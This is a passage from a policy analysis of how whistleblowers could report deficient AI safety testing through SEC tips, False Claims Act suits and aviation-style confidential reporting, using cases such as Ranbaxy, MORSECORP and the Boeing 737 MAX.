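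### When a weak safety test misleads investors

Some AI insiders may already be able to use the SEC program. US securities law prohibits companies from deceiving investors, so a tip about a deficient safety test could qualify if the company also misled investors about the test. The SEC would generally have to show that the company's statement about the test was false or misleading, that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company knew it was wrong or was reckless about its accuracy.

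This route also covers private companies, because the ban on fraud applies when they sell shares to investors in funding rounds and, sometimes, to their own staff. OpenAI was a private company when insiders complained to the SEC about its staff agreements in 2024. Listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, give the SEC more statements to check because they publish regular reports for investors. For a private developer, an investigator would look for the false claim in presentations to investors as well as in the system card.

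The hardest part may be showing that investors cared. Suppose a developer tells investors that its new model has passed biology tests and will go on sale in Europe in March, but the testers used the customer version. If a proper test would have delayed a product expected to earn $2 billion a year by three months, about $500 million in sales was at stake, and investors would clearly want to know. The same weak test on a model used only in-house might have no obvious effect on revenue. A general statement such as "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to support a case, but a claim that outside evaluators had four weeks with the model can be checked against the facts.

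In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private company that claimed to have transformed blood testing, of raising more than $700 million by misleading investors about its technology. The case is an encouraging precedent because it shows that false claims about a technical product can be securities fraud. But the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC for a $500,000 penalty, which by itself would be too small to trigger an award. An SB 53 fine wouldn't make up the shortfall, because the SEC pays for another authority's case only if the whistleblower also qualifies for an award in an SEC case.

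Some of the best witnesses might also have trouble qualifying. The SEC normally excludes information that people obtained because their main job is compliance or internal audit, or because they work for an outside firm hired to do such work or to investigate possible violations. This exclusion probably doesn't cover an engineer who builds biology tests, but it might cover a colleague who checks whether the company follows its SB 53 framework. It might also cover an outside evaluator, depending on what the developer hired it to do. California's subpoena to OpenAI probably wouldn't disqualify an employee unless investigators had also approached that person.

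People in excluded jobs can send a tip at any time, but to claim an award they generally must wait 120 days after telling a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. If a compliance officer told her supervisor about the wrong version in week six of the ten-week schedule, the wait would end about 13 weeks after the model went on sale. The wait would not apply if she reasonably believed that the company was about to obstruct an investigation, or that a tip was necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The rule has no exception for danger to the public, so the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would count only if it also threatened financial injury of that kind.

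## Letting insiders sue: the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower take a company to court herself, whereas a person who sends a tip to the SEC can do little if the agency ignores it. The Act dates from the Civil War and punishes people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. Most of the whistleblowers who sue under it, called relators, have accused healthcare companies of overbilling. A few have exposed falsified safety tests and false security scores, which are closer to what an AI insider would report.

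### From sealed complaint to award

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells helmets to the Army learns that her employer skipped the impact tests its contract requires. She hires a lawyer, because relators can't represent themselves, and the lawyer files a complaint in federal court under seal. The Justice Department receives a copy and a written account of her evidence, but the company doesn't. The seal lasts 60 days while the government investigates, and the court can extend it for good cause, as Judge Don Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. Extensions can last years. The department's records that Leder-Luis (2023) obtained in 2018 for *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* include fewer suits after 2012 because many later ones were still sealed.

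The department then decides whether to join the suit. If it does, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the engineer can continue without it, usually with a lawyer who gets paid only if she wins. The department can still join later, and it can ask the court to dismiss the suit even if she objects.

To win, she or the government must show that the fraud more likely than not happened. The company then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives 15–25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25–30% if it didn't. If the Army lost $2 million on the helmets, the company would owe $6 million before penalties, and the engineer would get between $900,000 and $1.8 million. Few cases go to trial, because companies tend to settle strong claims and relators tend to drop weak ones.

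### What the suits recover

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Each was a record at the time. The accompanying *Fraud Statistics* lists money from suits the government joined separately from money relators won on their own.

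| Period | Government joined | Government declined | Declined suits' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion | 12% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion | 43% |
| Since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion | 13% |

The 43% is misleading because it includes a judgment of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson drug company, in a suit that the relators took to trial alone. Janssen has appealed, and the government has not yet recovered any of the money, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without that judgment, declined suits would have brought in about $650 million, or 18% of the total. The long-run gap is still large, but it doesn't measure how much the government's lawyers add, because the department presumably joins the strongest cases.

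Most relators get far less than the awards that make headlines. Of the 3,269 completed healthcare suits Leder-Luis examined, 35.7% recovered any money. The median settlement was $1.5 million, the median award to the relator was $250,000, and the median suit lasted 2.6 years.

These figures can be applied to the AI engineer who stood to lose $1.2 million by reporting a weak test. She needed an award of more than $1.25 million because she saw only a 20% chance that the authority would act. If a suit raised that chance to 35.7%, about $260,000 would be enough, close to the median award. But suits eventually become public. The relator in one of the cybersecurity cases below sued as "Doe", and the Justice Department named him when it announced the settlement. If suing also raised her chance of retaliation from 50% to 80%, she would need about $1.3 million.

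### Deterrence in Medicare

Suits may also save money by stopping fraud that would otherwise have continued. Leder-Luis measured this effect in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. The study examined the four largest groups of similar suits that it could trace in Medicare's payment records.

It is hard to estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Leder-Luis built a comparison for each group from other kinds of care, or from hospitals that no relator had sued. Spending on a fraudulent procedure often rises unusually fast, so Leder-Luis also used comparisons whose spending had risen similarly, but in different years. The savings are the gap between comparison spending and actual spending over the five years after the first suit, minus any extra spending on substitute treatments.

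| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

In total, $1.9 billion in settlements was associated with $18.9 billion in savings. Over 90% of the savings came from the first group. Savings from the other three were about $1.5 billion, only one and a half times their settlements. The payment formula that hospitals exploited in the first group applied only until 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may explain part of the fall in spending after the first suit in November 2002.

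The total also depends on the method. It drops to $5.6 billion assuming spending would have stayed flat without the suits, and rises to $27.6 billion after adjusting for events that affected all kinds of care at once. Even the lowest figure is nearly three times the settlements. But these were among the largest successful suits, so the average suit probably saves much less. The estimates also leave out any effect on other kinds of fraud, which would make the savings larger.

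Leder-Luis points out that the Act bases a relator's award on money the government has already lost, although much of a suit's value may come from preventing future fraud. A relator therefore has little reason to sue over a small fraud caught early. This problem would be extreme for an AI insider who reported a weak test before release, because the government would not yet have paid for the model.

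### Do private suits invite weak claims?

Critics of the Act worry that large awards encourage people to sue on weak evidence, and the Medicare study offers them some support. Nearly two thirds of completed healthcare suits recovered nothing, and the number of settlements stayed at around 75 a year from 1995 while the number of suits kept growing. Leder-Luis cautions that a dismissal doesn't prove a claim was false, since some relators drop good cases because of the cost, and that some companies settle bad cases to avoid the risk of a trial.

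Weak claims also seem to cost the public little. Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent at most $108.5 million on healthcare suits by whistleblowers in fiscal 2018, when such suits brought in about $2 billion. The estimate leaves out what the accused companies spent on lawyers, for which no public data exist. Reassuringly, Dey and colleagues found that stronger incentives led to more suits without making them weaker.

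But this evidence comes from when people had to read documents themselves. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible fraud, and that lawyers fear this will lead to more false allegations. The Justice Department's figures show that about four fifths of the growth in suits since fiscal 2023 came from outside healthcare and defense. They don't show how many of the new relators were insiders, so the record number of suits is poor evidence that more employees are coming forward.

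### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

One of the best-known suits over falsified safety testing concerned Ranbaxy, then India's largest maker of generic drugs, where Dinesh Thakur was director of research information. Drug makers must store samples and test them at set intervals to check that a drug remains safe and effective until its expiry date. Ranbaxy did not run these stability tests at the required intervals and gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) false dates for them, according to The Chanler Group's *Ranbaxy Settles False Claims Allegations for $500M*. These failures correspond to skipped and misreported tests in AI safety testing.

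Thakur said the company knew of the problems and failed to correct them, which left him no choice but to alert the health authorities (Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013)). He also filed a qui tam suit, in 2007 judging by the case number in the law firm Wiley's *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*.

| Date | Event |
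|---|---|
| April 2003 | Start of the period in which Ranbaxy allegedly caused false claims |
| 2007 | Thakur files his suit |
| 2008 | The FDA bans about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the US market |
| 2009 | The FDA accuses Ranbaxy of falsifying data and stops reviewing drugs made at one of its plants |
| September 2010 | End of the period of alleged false claims |
| May 13, 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty and settles |

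The suit succeeded because federal health programs had paid for the drugs; lying to the FDA is not in itself a claim for money. RAPS's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges* reports that officials argued those programs should never have paid for drugs made this way.

Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million: $150 million as a criminal fine and forfeiture, and $350 million to settle the civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The law-firm summary *Generic Drug Manufacturer to Pay $500 Million* puts the federal share of the civil settlement at $231.8 million, with the rest going to the states. Thakur received $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share.

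The money took about six years to arrive. According to the dates in Business Standard, the alleged false claims continued for about three years after Thakur sued. The FDA, which did not have to wait for the court, moved faster. One of Thakur's lawyers said that his client was the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, Thakur's information helped to get drugs off the market about five years before anyone paid a fine. SB 53 provides for fines rather than bans, so California's Attorney General could not respond to a similar tip in the same way.

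### False cybersecurity scores

Recent suits against defense contractors are a closer technical parallel. Many contractors must follow a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. They grade their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110 and send the score to the Department of Defense. As with AI safety tests, the company does the assessment and the government sees the result.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the relator as Kevin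 Berich, the company's head of security. Berich filed his suit in 2023, and the subpoena followed by March of that year.

A former director of engineering at Raytheon brought another of these suits, which led to an $8.4 million settlement (Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*). In 2026 Honeywell Aerospace settled a suit by a former employee, Rachel Tenney, for just over $2 million, the Independent Tribune reports. Tenney had filed the suit more than four years earlier, on March 25, 2022 (*Honeywell Settlement Agreement*, 2026).

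Government assessors, as well as whistleblowers, find false scores. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* describes LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor that gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors checked its systems in February 2024 and gave it a score of −170.

| Contractor | Who exposed the problem | Settlement | Relator's award |
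|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | Head of security | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | Former director of engineering | $8.4 million | $1,512,000 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | Former employee | Just over $2 million | $375,823 |
| LOGZONE | Government assessors | $507,144 | None |

At least two of the three relators held senior technical jobs, which suggests the best-placed witness to a false AI test result may be the person who runs the testing. Each relator received about 18% of the settlement, but only the Raytheon award would have been enough for the AI engineer at her original odds. Nobody had to show that hackers had stolen anything. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even without an attack or data breach. This matters for AI because a weak biology test may never lead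 to visible harm.

Deficient AI safety testing would be harder to prove than deficient cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard lists specific controls, so two assessors can score the same company and compare results. No such list exists for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Berich could point to a gap of 246 points, whereas an AI engineer might have to argue over whether the testers tried hard enough. The engineer's case would be simpler if the developer had misstated a plain fact, such as how long outside evaluators had the model.

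### When the Act could reach an AI developer

The Act covers false claims for federal money. A developer that breaks its SB 53 framework has not made such a claim, however serious the breach. The Act also covers people who knowingly avoid paying money they owe the federal government, and a South Carolina jury returned a $15 million verdict on that basis in March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But a developer would owe an SB 53 fine to California, so that provision wouldn't apply either.

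The Act can apply when a developer sells its model to a federal agency. For example, the contract might require biology tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions. If the developer tests the customer version instead, certifies that it met the requirement and sends an invoice, the invoice could be a false claim. The developer must have known that the certification was false or been reckless about whether it was true. The Act can also reach subcontractors and others who do business with the government indirectly, according to O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), so a developer might be liable even if another company resold its model to the government.

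The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025). Fina and Suzor are lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers. Their figures are what the contracts could be worth, not what agencies paid, and much of the money may go to companies that don't train frontier models.

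Agencies could extend the Act's reach through their contracts. For example, an agency could make payment conditional on the developer keeping its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A relator could then sue if the developer broke a promise and billed the government anyway. The Act still wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only in-house, since no agency pays for it.

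### Would the agency have cared?

A false statement creates liability under the Act only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in its 2016 Escobar decision. The suit was brought by the parents of a teenager who died after treatment at a mental health clinic that had billed the government without disclosing that its staff lacked the required qualifications.

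The Court allowed such suits but called the standard for materiality demanding. A violation isn't material just because the contract makes compliance a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. Judges also look at what the government does when it learns of violations. A violation is probably material if the government usually refuses to pay over similar ones, but if it knows about the violation and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation isn't material.

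Publicity could damage an AI relator's case. If newspapers report that a developer rushed its tests and the agency still renews the contract, the developer can argue that the tests didn't matter to the agency. PubKGroup's *Court Finds Materiality Defeated by Government's Continued Payment* reports a ruling that accepted this kind of argument, in a case where the government had kept paying after news reports and congressional hearings. A sealed suit avoids some of this risk because it reaches the government before the public. But an agency that depends on a model might keep using it even after a confidential warning.

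### How much did the government lose?

Treble damages are three times the government's loss, which is hard to measure when a developer lies about a safety test. Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a model to summarize documents. The model does this well, but the developer lied about its biology tests. A court might decide that the agency would never have bought the model, that it overpaid slightly, or that it got what it paid for. The table shows what each decision would mean for a relator if the government joined the suit. The 5% discount used for the slight overpayment is invented.

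| What the court decides | Loss | Treble damages | Relator's award at 15–25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency would not have bought the model | $10 million | $30 million | $4.5–7.5 million |
| The model was worth 5% less | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $225,000–375,000 |
| The agency lost nothing | $0 | $0 | A share of any penalties |

This calculation is based on the loss on the contract, so it leaves out the danger to the public if the model could help someone build a weapon. A relator might therefore earn more by exposing a trivial lie on a large contract than a dangerous one on a small contract.

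Penalties can make up for small damages, but their total depends on the number of false claims. In the Janssen case, more than $1.2 billion of the judgment was penalties and $360 million was treble damages, according to an article about the appeal by Drew, Herbert and colleagues. A drug company can cause an enormous number of claims because each prescription may produce one, whereas an AI developer that bills an agency monthly makes twelve a year.

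### The government's power to end a suit

An insider's right to sue is only partly independent of the government. In September 2020, Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, which ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Over about two weeks, she repeatedly warned supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then told the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day. In January 2021 she filed a qui tam suit, and she later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data.

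The government first declined to join, then stepped in to have the suit dismissed. It argued that the claims had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit and of Jackson's retaliation claim. The lower court had found that Jackson had not adequately alleged either activity protected by the Act or Ventavia's knowledge of it.

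No court held a trial on her allegations, so this outcome doesn't settle whether the trial data were sound. Her case shows that a relator who challenges the testing of a product the government wants may have to persuade the government as well as the judge. An administration that considers a frontier model vital to national security could make similar arguments about policy and burden. An AI engineer who complains only about safety, without mentioning false claims for federal money, might also struggle to use the Act's protection against retaliation.

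### Can Congress let private people sue for the government?

Some judges doubt that qui tam suits are constitutional. Article II gives executive power to the President, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. A relator enforces federal law without being appointed by the President or answering to him. On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first federal judge to strike down the qui tam provisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues*. The relator, a doctor named Clarissa Zafirov, had accused her employer of sending false diagnosis codes to Medicare.

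Mizelle's ruling relied on the Appointments Clause, which governs how the government appoints its officers. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously set the ruling aside on September 1, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, relators aren't officers because they don't hold a continuing position. Their role ends with the case, they receive a single payment rather than a salary, and nobody can succeed them.

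The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the district court to decide whether relators exercise executive power without enough control by the President. The Fifth Circuit is considering the same question in another suit, and Janssen has raised it in its appeal to the Third Circuit. That court heard argument in March 2026 and then referred the case to a mediator. Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have voiced constitutional concerns, according to the National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026). The Justice Department still defends the Act.

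The government's power to dismiss suits like Jackson's may help that defense, because it gives the executive branch a way to control relators. For now, an AI insider can sue, but a case filed today could easily still be pending when the courts settle the constitutional question. A program like the SEC's avoids this problem because officials decide which cases to bring.

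## Anonymity and immunity: what aviation reporting shows

Award programs and qui tam suits pay whistleblowers only when the government collects money. The busiest reporting system in US aviation instead relies on the regulator's promise not to use the reports to punish anyone. Pilots, mechanics and others send in more than 100,000 reports a year. People can accuse their employer of breaking safety rules through a separate process under a law known as AIR21, which produces a few hundred complaints a year.

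### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

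The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program the following spring and ran it alone for about a year, with little success. The agency recognized that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore paid NASA, which has no such power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, is the best-known example of confidential immunity reporting, in which people tell a neutral body about safety problems, often their own errors, in return for anonymity and relief from penalties.

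### From a pilot's error to a safety alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends below her assigned altitude, and spends about half an hour describing the mistake on a NASA form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. They then remove everything that could identify her, send back the strip with her name and the date, and destroy the original, so NASA could not name her even if the FAA asked.

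The returned strip can protect her from penalties. The FAA may still learn of the error from another source, such as radar, and find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her license if she meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found that she broke its rules in the previous five years.

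A made-up example shows why pilots use the system. If there is a 10% chance that the FAA will notice a pilot's error, and a suspension would cost her $30,000 in pay, reporting the error is worth $3,000 to her. She risks almost nothing by reporting and doesn't have to accuse her boss, whereas the AI engineer in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $600,000 for giving a tip.

The promise of confidentiality has limits. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name on it. NASA also sends accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. It tells people not to submit either kind. A reporter who describes a deliberate violation that isn't a crime stays anonymous, but she can't use the strip to avoid a penalty.

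When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it can't order them to act. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on a stretch of pavement that crews might mistake for a taxiway. After another, an FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280.

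Other reports go into a public database and a monthly newsletter, and researchers use them to study problems such as fatigue and miscommunication. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What the number of reports leaves out

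In 2025 NASA expected to receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a filing with the White House budget office. Individuals would submit only 18,900 of these directly, and airlines would forward the other 107,100, or 85%, from their own reporting programs. Because most reports go through the employer first, the system's high volume doesn't show that aviation workers prefer an outside body to their employer.

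The mix of reporters is also uneven. Of the 9,881 reports in April 2026, half came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 3% from mechanics, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). The waiver gives pilots good reason to report an error that radar may have recorded anyway. A mechanic whose mistake left no trace gains less from it, so the database probably undercounts such mistakes.

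A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. When they rose again in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A decline is also ambiguous. ACSF, a charter-flight safety group, notes in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that monthly reports to its program fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggests that flying may have become safer, but also that fewer people may be reporting.

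NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't check whether the reports are true. This is reasonable when the aim is to spot hazards, because a false alarm takes up an hour or so of an airport manager's time. An authority that wanted to fine somebody would need much better evidence.

### Accusing an employer under AIR21

Suppose a mechanic sees her supervisor sign off on an inspection nobody carried out. She can report this to the FAA under AIR21, a law passed in 2000. The FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* says the law covers employees of US airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and of their contractors and subcontractors. The FAA investigates the safety allegation. If the company retaliates, the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates that separately.

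According to FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, the FAA keeps the whistleblower's name from the company, and its inspectors don't reveal that a whistleblower prompted their visit. She does have to tell the FAA who she is, although it has a separate hotline for anonymous reports. But if she asks OSHA for protection, OSHA has to give the company her name and allegations so that the company can respond.

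A whistleblower who is dismissed has 90 days after learning of the retaliation to file a complaint with OSHA. She must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If OSHA sides with her, it can order the company to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and compensate her for other losses. Either side can then ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge.

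OSHA rarely reaches a finding in the employee's favor. The table adds up its figures for OSHA decisions from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | AIR21 cases | Share of AIR21 cases | Share under all the laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 13 | 3% | 1% |
| Settled | 81 | 17% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 330 | 68% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 60 | 12% | 16% |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 0% | 2% |

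About one in five AIR21 complainants had their complaints upheld or settled. The figures don't show how much they received, and a company may settle a weak case to save legal fees. They also don't show how many of the 330 dismissed complaints were unfounded, since retaliation is hard to prove when a company can point to some other fault. Complainants did somewhat better in fiscal 2016, when OSHA upheld 8 of 118 complaints, according to its *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*.

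The last row of the table reflects a weakness in AIR21. Unlike several other whistleblower laws, it doesn't allow people to take a slow case to federal court. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017, and the case was still going when he died in March 2024.

OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while complaints rose, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Labor Department has proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new office that would handle AIR21 and more than 20 similar laws. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers would send their complaints to the same department.

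The safety allegations fare little better than the retaliation complaints. The Seattle Times examined 728 whistleblower complaints that the FAA received from 2020 to 2023, Flying reports. The FAA dismissed nearly 40% before the fact-finding stage and found a violation in about 8.5% of the total, or about 14% of the complaints it looked into. The agency disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed.

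Some complaints gave too little information or repeated earlier allegations. But the newspaper concluded that nobody can know how many of the dismissed complaints had merit, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA’s Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. A low success rate could mean the tips were poor or the FAA didn't look hard enough.

### A botched test and a falsified one

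The two routes differ in almost everything that matters to a person deciding whether to report.

| | NASA's reporting system | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | The reporter's own error, or a hazard | The employer's violation, or retaliation |
| Who learns the reporter's name | NASA, for a short time | The FAA, and the company if the reporter files with OSHA |
| What the reporter can gain | Relief from a penalty | Correction of the problem, or a remedy for retaliation |
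| Yearly volume | About 126,000 reports | About 180 safety complaints and 70 retaliation cases |
| Can the regulator punish anyone because of it? | No, except for crimes and accidents | Yes |

NASA's system gets honest reports partly because it can't produce enforcement cases. The FAA has agreed not to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, apart from the two exceptions. The system is therefore designed so that few penalties result from its 126,000 reports.

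In AI, this arrangement would suit honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer gives outside testers the customer version of a model because she picked the wrong file. She could report it without fear, and the host could warn every developer to check which version its testers received. In one real case, a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the open internet, an error that other companies would want to hear about.

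Aviation-style reporting would work badly if a manager had told the engineer to use the wrong version. NASA removes the names of everyone mentioned in a report, not just the reporter's. An AI host that did the same would remove the manager's name and probably the company's, so California's Attorney General would learn only that some developer had run a weak test. If the deception were a crime, a host following NASA's rules would forward the report with the engineer's name on it, which would be worse for her. She would be better off giving a tip to an authority that protects her identity and can investigate.

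Developers could also abuse immunity. If it covered deliberate violations, a developer might shorten a test, report itself and avoid the fine. The FAA prevents this by limiting the waiver to inadvertent violations and by remaining free to act on evidence from other sources. A reporting system for AI testing would need both rules, although it can be hard to tell whether a rushed team forgot a setting or chose not to check it.

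### What Boeing's employees knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult case for the idea that insiders will warn a regulator. Aviation had NASA's reporting system, AIR21 and an FAA hotline, and several people at Boeing knew about parts of a design problem years before it killed anyone.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. Another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, which killed 157.

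A June 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general and the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 describe who knew what.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result catastrophic | Boeing doesn't share the result, although the usual assumption is that pilots respond within 4 seconds |
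| 2013 | Staff discuss presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | Officials see it as a modification and don't examine it closely |
| 2015 | An engineer asks by email whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | The FAA doesn't see the email |
| 2016 | Boeing makes MCAS more powerful and extends it to low speeds | Flight-test staff know, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training do not |
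| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, tells a colleague that MCAS is "running rampant" in the simulator and that he unknowingly lied to regulators | The FAA receives the messages in October 2019 |

A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. Neither report describes a Boeing employee taking any of these concerns to the FAA before the first crash.

The people who knew most may not have realized how the problems were connected. The test pilot knew that a pilot could react too slowly, while the engineer was worried about the sensor. Officials who set pilot training didn't know that the software had become more powerful. An AI developer that divides up its testing could have the same problem.

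Some of these employees were supposed to act for the FAA, which lets manufacturers' staff do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in that role. The House committee found that some of them knew about the slow reaction in the simulator and did not report it. Having a formal duty to the regulator did not remove their fear of the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such staff, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

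The clearest internal warning before the crashes was about the factory rather than MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 production line, urged his superiors to shut the line down because exhausted workers were making mistakes under schedule pressure. Boeing kept it running, and Pierson then took his concerns to the chief executive and the board. He went to federal agencies only after the second crash.

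Even information that reached the FAA had limited effect. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond to a false activation, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. An earlier tip about MCAS might have prompted a closer review before certification, but the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying makes it hard to assume that a tip would have stopped the plane.

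Reports to NASA's system between the crashes revealed a little of the problem. In November 2018 a MAX captain reported that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Two other reports described the nose dropping after the crew engaged the autopilot. Those incidents probably had a different cause, because MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off. Pilots could see that the manual was poor, but they had no access to the 2012 simulator result. A reporting system used mainly by a product's operators is unlikely to reveal what the product's designers left out of a certification file.

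In April 2019, after the second crash, CNN reported that at least four current or former Boeing employees had called the FAA's hotline about the MAX earlier that month. Investigators obtained the most damaging emails and messages by demanding company records. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which named manufacturers' employees in AIR21's protections. The act also expanded the mandate of the FAA's whistleblower office, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office* (2022) describes.

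### The surge after the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

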